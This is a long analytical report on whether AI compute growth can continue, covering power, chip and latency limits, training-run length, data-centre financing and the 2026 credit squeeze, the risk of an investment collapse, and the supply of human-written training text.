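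The same method gives a later date for the current trend. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, according to an estimate that Lohn and Musser consider more accurate than their own. If the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5× a year from there, it will pass today's US GDP of about $30 trillion around the end of 2032. The trend therefore has to end before then, probably well before.

### Power, chips and latency

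In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Apart from the supply of training data, it examined these limits:

| Limit | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
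| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit to slow growth. It estimated the power needed by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these chips needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then have to increase only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

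To judge whether a developer could get that much, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity of all US data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030, with about 30 GW of it for AI. Construction plans have since become much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American developers will complete 183 GW by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. It adds that reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips, so some of these plans may be late or fail.

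Actual construction is growing quickly too. Spending on U.S. data center buildings, not counting the servers inside, rose 73% in a year to a record annual pace of $85 billion (Downing, 2026). By July 2026 the world's AI chips drew tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The largest AI sites are still far smaller than past trends imply for 2030. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. If those trends continued, the largest system of 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the most computing capacity of any site in spring 2026. It has about 1.1 GW of power. To reach 9 GW by 2030, the power of the largest site would have to grow about 1.7× a year. That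 is much slower than the growth in compute, but American power stations of up to 1 GW have typically taken two to six years to build.

Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the parts together. Memory and packaging limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Suppliers have expanded both quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips they ship has grown 4.0× to 4.5× a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its Google TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It shipped about 65% more chips, and each was more powerful on average.

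A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would occupy about 21 million H100s for nine months at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of about 20 million H100s.

Latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of training, is a more distant limit. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model. The next step can't begin until they finish. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size they make training less efficient. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the latency limit in late 2030. Faster connections between chips could raise that limit.

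In 2026 AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. For now, supply limits the growth of AI compute more than demand does, unlike when growth in flight speed ended and aircraft makers had trouble finding buyers.

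### How long can a training run be?

A simple model gives the limit of about nine months on run length. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts T years earlier, it gets T years of computing, but it has to use the chips and methods available at the start. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of G each year, the value of the run is proportional to

T / G^T

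This is greatest when T = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 a year, and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Then G is 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the best training run, and if they improve 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit on run length falls to 5.7 months. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs would last about seven and a half months at the end of 2026, so some labs may already have reached the limit. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless labs add chips faster than before.

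### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this would slow the growth of labs' compute. Returns on AI are too uncertain for investors to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide on the next one. How often they can decide depends on the lead time, which grows with the size of the investment:

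| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

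Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay the cluster until about 2035.

That delay seems too long. At 2.2× a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would slow to 10^(1/3.9), or 1.8× a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so it would take about seven years instead of just over five. The cluster would arrive in 2032, about two years late.

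Epoch AI notes that the delays accumulate. But even if the first step takes one extra year and the second takes two, the total delay is only 2.6 years. For a five-year delay, each step would have to take 2.7 years longer than on the old trend. That is about the full lead time of a very large data centre, so the calculation apparently adds the whole lead time to each step. Only the increase in lead times should count, because the 2.2× trend already includes the time to build at today's scale. Epoch AI also implies at one point that a tenfold step adds 8 months, not a year, which would reduce the delay to 1.2 years.

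Companies can sometimes build faster than the table suggests. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it expected the site to become the world's largest AI data centre at the start of 2028.

Labs can also avoid the wait by renting what others have built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s. A deal like this gives one lab more chips almost immediately but doesn't increase the world's supply.

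### The share of the world's chips

If training runs grow 5× a year and the world's available compute grows 2.5×, the share that the largest run needs doubles every year. The time until it reaches a limit is

years = log(limit / current share) / log(5 / 2.5)

A run that uses 5% of the world's compute would need all of it in about 4.3 years. No developer could get that much, because other companies need chips too and each lab has users to serve. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might have a third of the power capacity for AI and use 80% of that for one training run, which makes 26% of the total. The table uses this as a more realistic limit:

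| Share of world compute now | Years until 26% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The current share is uncertain because labs rarely disclose their training compute. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 5% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Companies have bought many more chips since then, so 5% is probably too high even for a run that uses the whole site. But a fivefold error in the share changes the date by only 2.3 years.

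The calculation also assumes that training runs have stopped getting longer. While their length still grows 1.4× a year, the share of chips they need also grows about 1.4× a year, instead of doubling. The share therefore becomes a much tighter constraint once runs reach their maximum length.

Labs' total compute, including the chips they use for experiments and for serving users, leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together had less than half. OpenAI's compute had grown about 4× a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and both growth rates continue, their share will reach 80% in about five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5× a year, they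 will reach it in about three years.

After that, the labs' compute could keep growing 4× a year only if the whole industry's did. Even if chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, spending on AI infrastructure would have to grow 2.7× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or a sixth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI itself dramatically sped up economic growth.

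### Signs of a slowdown in 2026

Growth in newly sold chip capacity has fallen from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since 2024. Much of this drop reflects an unusual 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI found they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had reported no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. If growth stays low once Rubin sells in large numbers, a lull between generations will no longer explain it.

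Some other measures are still growing faster than 2.5× a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. This estimate is based on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites. Simulations that allowed for errors in the data gave rates from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a return to the trend, with Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. But that is about 30% below the trend line, which passes 5 million by then. The largest site's computing capacity would grow only about 2.2× a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. The schedule could change, and Epoch AI thinks delays are more likely than early completions.

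Labs are also still spending much more on compute each year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3× a year. Growth in the industry total could still be slowing, because the largest labs can grow faster than the industry while their share rises.

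### The case for a slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that funding can't keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a huge commercial success by then. The argument compares the largest training systems of different years:

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10^18 | – |
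| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, on trend | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030, on trend | – | – | $770 billion |

The performance of the largest AI systems grew about 3.55× a year, and their cost grew 2.35× a year. Nesov considers the system this trend implies for 2028 borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone will pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become far more capable by then. When spending stops growing, compute will grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov estimates will increase 1.4× a year. The doubling time for compute would then lengthen from under seven months to about two years. If the trend held until 2028, the largest systems would be 2,000 times as powerful as in 2022, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

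Nesov's 2026 figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is close to the 1.0 million that Epoch AI expected there in November 2026. The 2028 figure looks harder to reach. It is equivalent to about 15 million H100s, four times as many as Epoch AI expects at the largest site at the start of that year. A lab could connect several sites for one training run, but this is still uncommon. If no lab does it at that scale, growth will slow before Nesov's date.

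Several commenters thought the later slowdown would be milder. One expected Nvidia's high profit margins to shrink, which could make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that even a saving of about 60% would happen only once and would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years.

Another commenter calculated growth from the supply of chips instead of from spending. At the time, AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips, so output could grow quickly by taking capacity from other products. Once AI had taken that capacity, growth would depend on new factories. The commenter expected growth of 1.3× a year from higher production and 1.2× from better chips, for a total of about 1.56× a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 23.

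Recent prices also suggest that performance per dollar is growing slightly faster than Nesov's 1.4× a year. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. Over nine years, that is 1.49× a year, which would move the projected date from 2050 to 2047. But chip makers have kept improving their products by spending more and more on research. If chip sales stopped growing, research budgets might too, and performance per dollar would then improve more slowly.

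One commenter expected that if the growth of compute slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because labs need time to learn how to use larger systems.

In late 2026 Nesov described a gradual slowdown in the growth of model size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By this rough estimate, the largest practical models had 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will have 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase would take twice as long as the one before, rising from one year to two and then to four.

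### What would a plateau take?

Even if spending stopped growing, compute would not level off soon. Suppose companies have been buying 2.5 times as much compute each year, each chip lasts five years, and yearly spending then stays constant. The total capacity in use would grow as follows:

| Years after spending levels off | Growth if performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49× a year | Growth if it stops rising |
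|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| 5 | 1.5× | None |

While chips keep improving, growth settles at 49% a year, far above the 10% threshold for a plateau. If chips stop improving in the same year that spending levels off, capacity still grows for four more years, and an analyst could confirm a plateau only after six. Compute would level off sooner only if companies cut their spending, or if governments or the labs limited compute.

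## Could investment in AI collapse?

A collapse in AI investment is possible, but slower growth is more likely. In late 2026 companies were still spending record amounts, and customers were taking new computing capacity almost as fast as its owners could install it. But several of the largest builders had begun to spend more cash than their businesses generated, so further growth depended on lenders and shareholders, some of whom were pulling back. Even if purchases of new chips halved, total capacity would probably keep growing for about four years, because the chips already installed would keep running.

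### Spending in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The last column of the table shows when each company's spending was due to overtake the cash from its operations, according to trend lines that Epoch AI fitted to data up to March 2026.

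| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Plan for all of 2026 | Spending due to overtake cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other companies' figures. Alphabet's figure matches its published results. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon's own figure was $75.9 billion. The higher figure in the table includes equipment Amazon acquires through long leases.

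Forecasters disagree about how fast capital expenditure will grow. The research firm TrendForce expects it to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce's totals also include Oracle and four Chinese companies. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, followed by a plateau of $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. But analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026).

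Epoch AI's trend lines show capital expenditure growing 70% a year and operating cash flow growing 23%, with total capital expenditure for these four companies and Oracle overtaking their total operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, the companies would need outside money for 28% of their capital expenditure one year after that point and 48% two years after.

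Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter, which was sooner than expected for Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported these results. One quarter may not be representative, and Alphabet's included a European fine and a large inventory of chips for sale. Over twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, 70% less than a year earlier.

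All of these companies remain profitable. A company pays for a chip upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over several years, so it can report record profits while running short of cash.

### How the money reaches a data centre

When their own cash runs short, the big cloud companies can sell ordinary bonds. They and related companies such as Nvidia sold $225 billion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from the rating agency S&P reported by Fortune (2026). The cloud companies also use special purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to own a project and borrow against it.

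Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, is funded mostly by debt. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A financing vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90% of the project's value, and Meta's rent is meant to repay it. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years if it makes up any shortfall when the site is sold. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites an estimate that the project has $1.12 of income for every $1 of debt payments due, so an 11% drop in income would use up the margin.

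AI labs have less cash and a shorter record, so their suppliers vouch for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU chips:

1. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a special purpose vehicle.
2. The vehicle buys the chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
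4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without that support pays 8.5%, partly because those investors would also be repaid last.

Specialised cloud firms, or neoclouds, are more vulnerable. They borrow to buy chips, which they rent out. CoreWeave, one of the largest, got about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. One of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it, so CoreWeave will need new customers at good prices before the loan is repaid. Nvidia has promised to buy some of CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032.

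Many of these loans depend on the same few companies. When S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the vehicles financing two of Meta's data centres. Schmedders argues that if a few technology giants cut their plans, many investments would lose value at once and lenders would hold back from new projects, which could cause a crisis even if nobody defaulted. Guarantees from suppliers help when one customer fails, but they are less reliable in a general downturn, because Broadcom and Nvidia would have to pay out just as their chip sales were falling.

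Construction delays are another danger, because developers must pay interest on their loans even while a late data centre earns no rent. Developers of Lake Mariner, a site for Anthropic, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, so a year's delay would cost about $248 million in interest. At least 47 large American projects faced delays, withdrawals or bans in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

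### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

New AI-related borrowing worldwide fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in the Axios report *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026). June was unusually high, so the drop exaggerates the slowdown. Morgan Stanley counted $236 billion in the first five months of the year, or about $47 billion a month (Zawya, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, September's borrowing was about half that monthly average.

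Lenders became more cautious. JPMorgan's chief executive confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds rose above 15% in October, while most of the company's existing debt costs about 7%. *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (金融界, 2026) reports that insurance against default by Oracle, SpaceX or Broadcom had become as expensive as it usually is for companies with junk ratings.

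Stock-market and private investors hesitated too. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI lowered the target of a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion.

Financially strong companies could still raise money, however. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, borrowed $40 billion. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and a committee of its directors argued for doing so "before even more companies have absorbed available capital". Bank of America's analysts also thought capital remained ample for companies with good credit ratings. Lenders seem to have become choosier while continuing to finance the industry.

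The squeeze had hardly affected the largest companies' plans by the end of October. The upper end of their combined planned spending for 2026 was only $5 billion lower than in July, because Microsoft was waiting for late deliveries. Smaller builders are more exposed. SB Energy, a developer mostly owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, but it has yet to complete a data centre and has put its share sale on hold.

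Epoch AI had concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit the largest labs' compute in the near term. Its main evidence was that investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the lab's revenue rose sharply. The autumn's events weaken this conclusion for borrowers not backed by a strong supplier.

### Are customers paying enough?

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but the article reports that it brought in more cash than it spent. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the previous quarter to 47%, which would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year if sustained. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future,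 mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it can afford the spending only if it keeps growing quickly.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Next Web reported in November that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Most of the $430 billion in future revenue that SB Energy has under contract is supposed to come from OpenAI.

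In early November, Rike and Buchanan called Anthropic's initial public offering "high wire". The offering would let the company raise money from stock-market investors as well as lenders. It also exposes the company's finances to public scrutiny while investors are nervous.

Owners of computing capacity have no trouble finding customers. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that it was "largely sold out through 2027". *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips rose 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its graphics processors in use and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Amazon's cloud division had $578 billion of unfulfilled orders.

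Those orders are weaker evidence than the rising rents for old chips. The backlog consists of other companies' commitments to spend, and part of it will disappear if OpenAI or Anthropic can't pay. The rents show what customers will pay now for hardware that many investors expected to lose value quickly.

Warren and Gildea compare revenue with costs directly. They estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, and that it must grow 64% a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years. Growth of 64% for two years multiplies revenue by 2.7. If "cover" means exactly matching costs, yearly costs will be almost four times as high as today. The result then depends heavily on growth:

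| Revenue growth per year | Share of yearly costs covered after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 149% |

Amazon expects its whole cloud division to grow a little over 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. That would be below the required rate, but the division also sells many older services. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121% in a year and CoreWeave's revenue grew 168%, both well above the required rate.

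The 143% figure does not guarantee a comfortable margin. If 30% of the revenue came from AI labs spending their investors' money, the other 70% would only just cover costs. The margin also depends on how long chips last. If chips account for 60% of yearly costs and last four years instead of the six assumed in the estimate, costs would be 30% higher and coverage would drop to 110%.

Warren and Gildea note that buyers can cut orders for chips that have not arrived. This would protect data centre owners from overbuilding, but a collapse in chip sales would begin with many buyers cutting orders at once.

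The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic. It estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI. The $8.5 trillion is only 21% more than the $7 trillion that Gartner expects AI providers to spend on infrastructure by 2030. Gartner therefore seems to assume that revenue up to 2030 must cover all of that spending, although chips bought in 2029 would earn most of their revenue later. But this can't explain all of the $4.9 trillion gap.

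### The four bubble factors

Of the four factors that Goldfarb and Kirsch found to make bubbles more likely, AI clearly has three.

Nobody knows who will make the profits from AI. Chip makers earn most of them now, but labs, cloud companies or businesses that use AI could do so later. Amazon's chief executive expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two to three years, which would make it hard for any lab to charge high prices. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030.

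The public can also buy shares in firms whose only business is AI, such as CoreWeave, and Anthropic's offering would add a much larger firm of this kind. However, most of the spending comes from companies with other large businesses. A fall in AI revenue would hurt Amazon, for example, but the company would still earn money from retail.

The shared narrative is that exponential growth will continue. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the industry's belief that the technology will improve, and demand for it and the supply of chips, power and data will grow, at ever-faster rates. The competing story that AI is a bubble is now also widespread, and may make some investors more careful.

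There is less evidence of novice investors. CoreWeave's lenders include experienced investors such as Blackstone, Carlyle and a manager of Canadian pensions. But even they have little experience of lending against AI chips, and they have no record of how much the chips sell for when many borrowers default at once.

These factors suggest that a fall in AI share prices is likely. It may have already started, because companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November.

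### How likely is a collapse?

Sceptics have a strong argument that the debt market is too small to fund the planned spending on AI. 赵's *AI债务泡沫要破了？* reports that Goldman Sachs estimated the large cloud companies could take on only about $510 billion more debt if they borrowed as heavily as big American banks. Goldman's analysts expect five of these companies to spend $5.8 trillion on AI between 2025 and 2030. That much debt would cover less than a tenth of the spending, and the companies would have to get the rest from customers or shareholders.

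Optimists can answer that these companies generate a lot of cash. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September, $42.4 billion less than its capital expenditure, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Without outside finance, Amazon would have to cut that expenditure by about a fifth, and Alphabet, judging by its third quarter, by about a sixth.

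A credit crisis alone would therefore probably not halve investment by the largest companies. For that to happen, they would have to decide that demand no longer justified the spending, or lose AI revenue because labs and neoclouds had failed. Existing contracts would also slow any decline. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend beyond 2031.

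A company's bond prices imply a probability that it will default. According to Parekh, the New York Times reported in October that CoreWeave's bonds implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss its obligations. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a safe bond yields 5%, a bond yielding 15% pays an extra 10 percentage points. If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, that extra yield compensates them for a default risk of about 17% a year, or 60% over five years. The default risk investors actually expect is lower, because part of the extra yield is their reward for taking the risk. Such estimates can also change quickly, as CoreWeave's shares then rose 31% in a week in November after it reported strong results.

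The chance that one indebted company fails is a poor guide to what will happen to total investment. Here, a collapse means that investment stays below half its peak for three years. If investment peaked at 2026's $777 billion, it would have to fall below about $390 billion a year, less than the $416 billion invested in 2025. If it first reached the forecast $1.1 trillion in 2027, the threshold would be $550 billion, about a third more than was invested in 2025. A collapse of that size within the next few years is less likely than not. Much less would have to go wrong for spending to slow sharply or stay flat for a few years.

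### What a bust would do to computing capacity

Suppose the computing power bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually and each chip lasts five years. Purchases then fall to half their peak and stay there. The table shows total capacity relative to the end of the peak year in two cases. In the first, buyers add half as much computing power each year as at the peak. In the second, they spend half as much money each year, but performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49× a year.

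| Years after the peak | Half the computing power | Half the money, improving chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| 3 | 1.8× | 3.0× |
| 4 | 1.8× | 4.2× |
| 5 | 1.5× | 5.8× |

Capacity keeps growing at first in a bust because few of the installed chips are old. Suppose purchases are 1 unit in the peak year and were 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and 0.026 units in the four years before it, counting backwards. Only the oldest 0.026 units retire in the first year of the bust, so purchases would have to fall by more than 97% for total capacity to shrink that year.

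In the first case, capacity falls 17% in the fifth year, when the chips from the peak year are retired, and then stays level. In the second, it never falls. The actual outcome would probably be somewhere between the two, since chip makers with lower sales would have less to spend on research. In both cases, growth is far slower than before the bust, when capacity would have multiplied almost 100-fold in five years.

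These results depend heavily on how long chips are assumed to last. If they last only three years, capacity in the first case peaks at 1.3 times its starting level after two years and is 4% below its starting level after three. Owners would have reason to keep old chips longer in a bust, because a chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Alphabet assumes that its servers last six years.

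Training compute could fall sooner than total computing capacity. A lab that needs money can move chips from research to serving paying customers within weeks or months, if there is enough demand. Its largest training runs might then shrink while the world's capacity is still growing.

*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that a crash like the telecoms bust could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than optical fibre, and servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. But the other 35% went into data centres, parts of which last up to 40 years. After a crash, a buyer could get a site with a working power connection at a low price and fill it with new chips, without waiting years for construction.

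## What happens when human-written training data runs out?

Public human-written text is the one AI input that developers can't get much more of by spending more. If past trends continue, the largest training runs will use all the good text on the public web sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse that text in later runs, but they won't have a larger supply to draw on. They are already adding AI-generated text, which works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Generating text takes extra compute, however, and this approach has a weaker record in work that only people can judge.

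### Why larger models have needed more text

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.8 English words. A model with few parameters can't absorb everything in a huge dataset, while a model with many parameters soon learns all it can from a small one. So for any amount of compute, some balance between parameters and text works best. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at about 20 tokens per parameter.

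Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so their rule gives

tokens needed = √(20/6 × training compute)

The calculated optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times as much compute calls for only 10 times as much text. If training compute grows 5× a year, datasets have to grow 2.2× a year. For Chinchilla, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the calculation gives 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount it was trained on. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on only about 2.

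Many developers now overtrain their models, which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests. The smaller model then costs less to serve to users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about ten times what the rule suggests.

### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. The revised calculation works as follows:

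- Google's search index contains about 250 billion web pages.
- An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
- A token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each.
- Only 10% to 40% of this text, once duplicates are gone, is good enough to train on.
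- Models can learn from the same text several times, which is worth as much as having up to five times as much of it.

The 95% interval for the raw stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, mainly because the size of Google's index is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These usable-stock estimates include repeated training on the same text. If a fifth of the raw text is good enough to use, there are about 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

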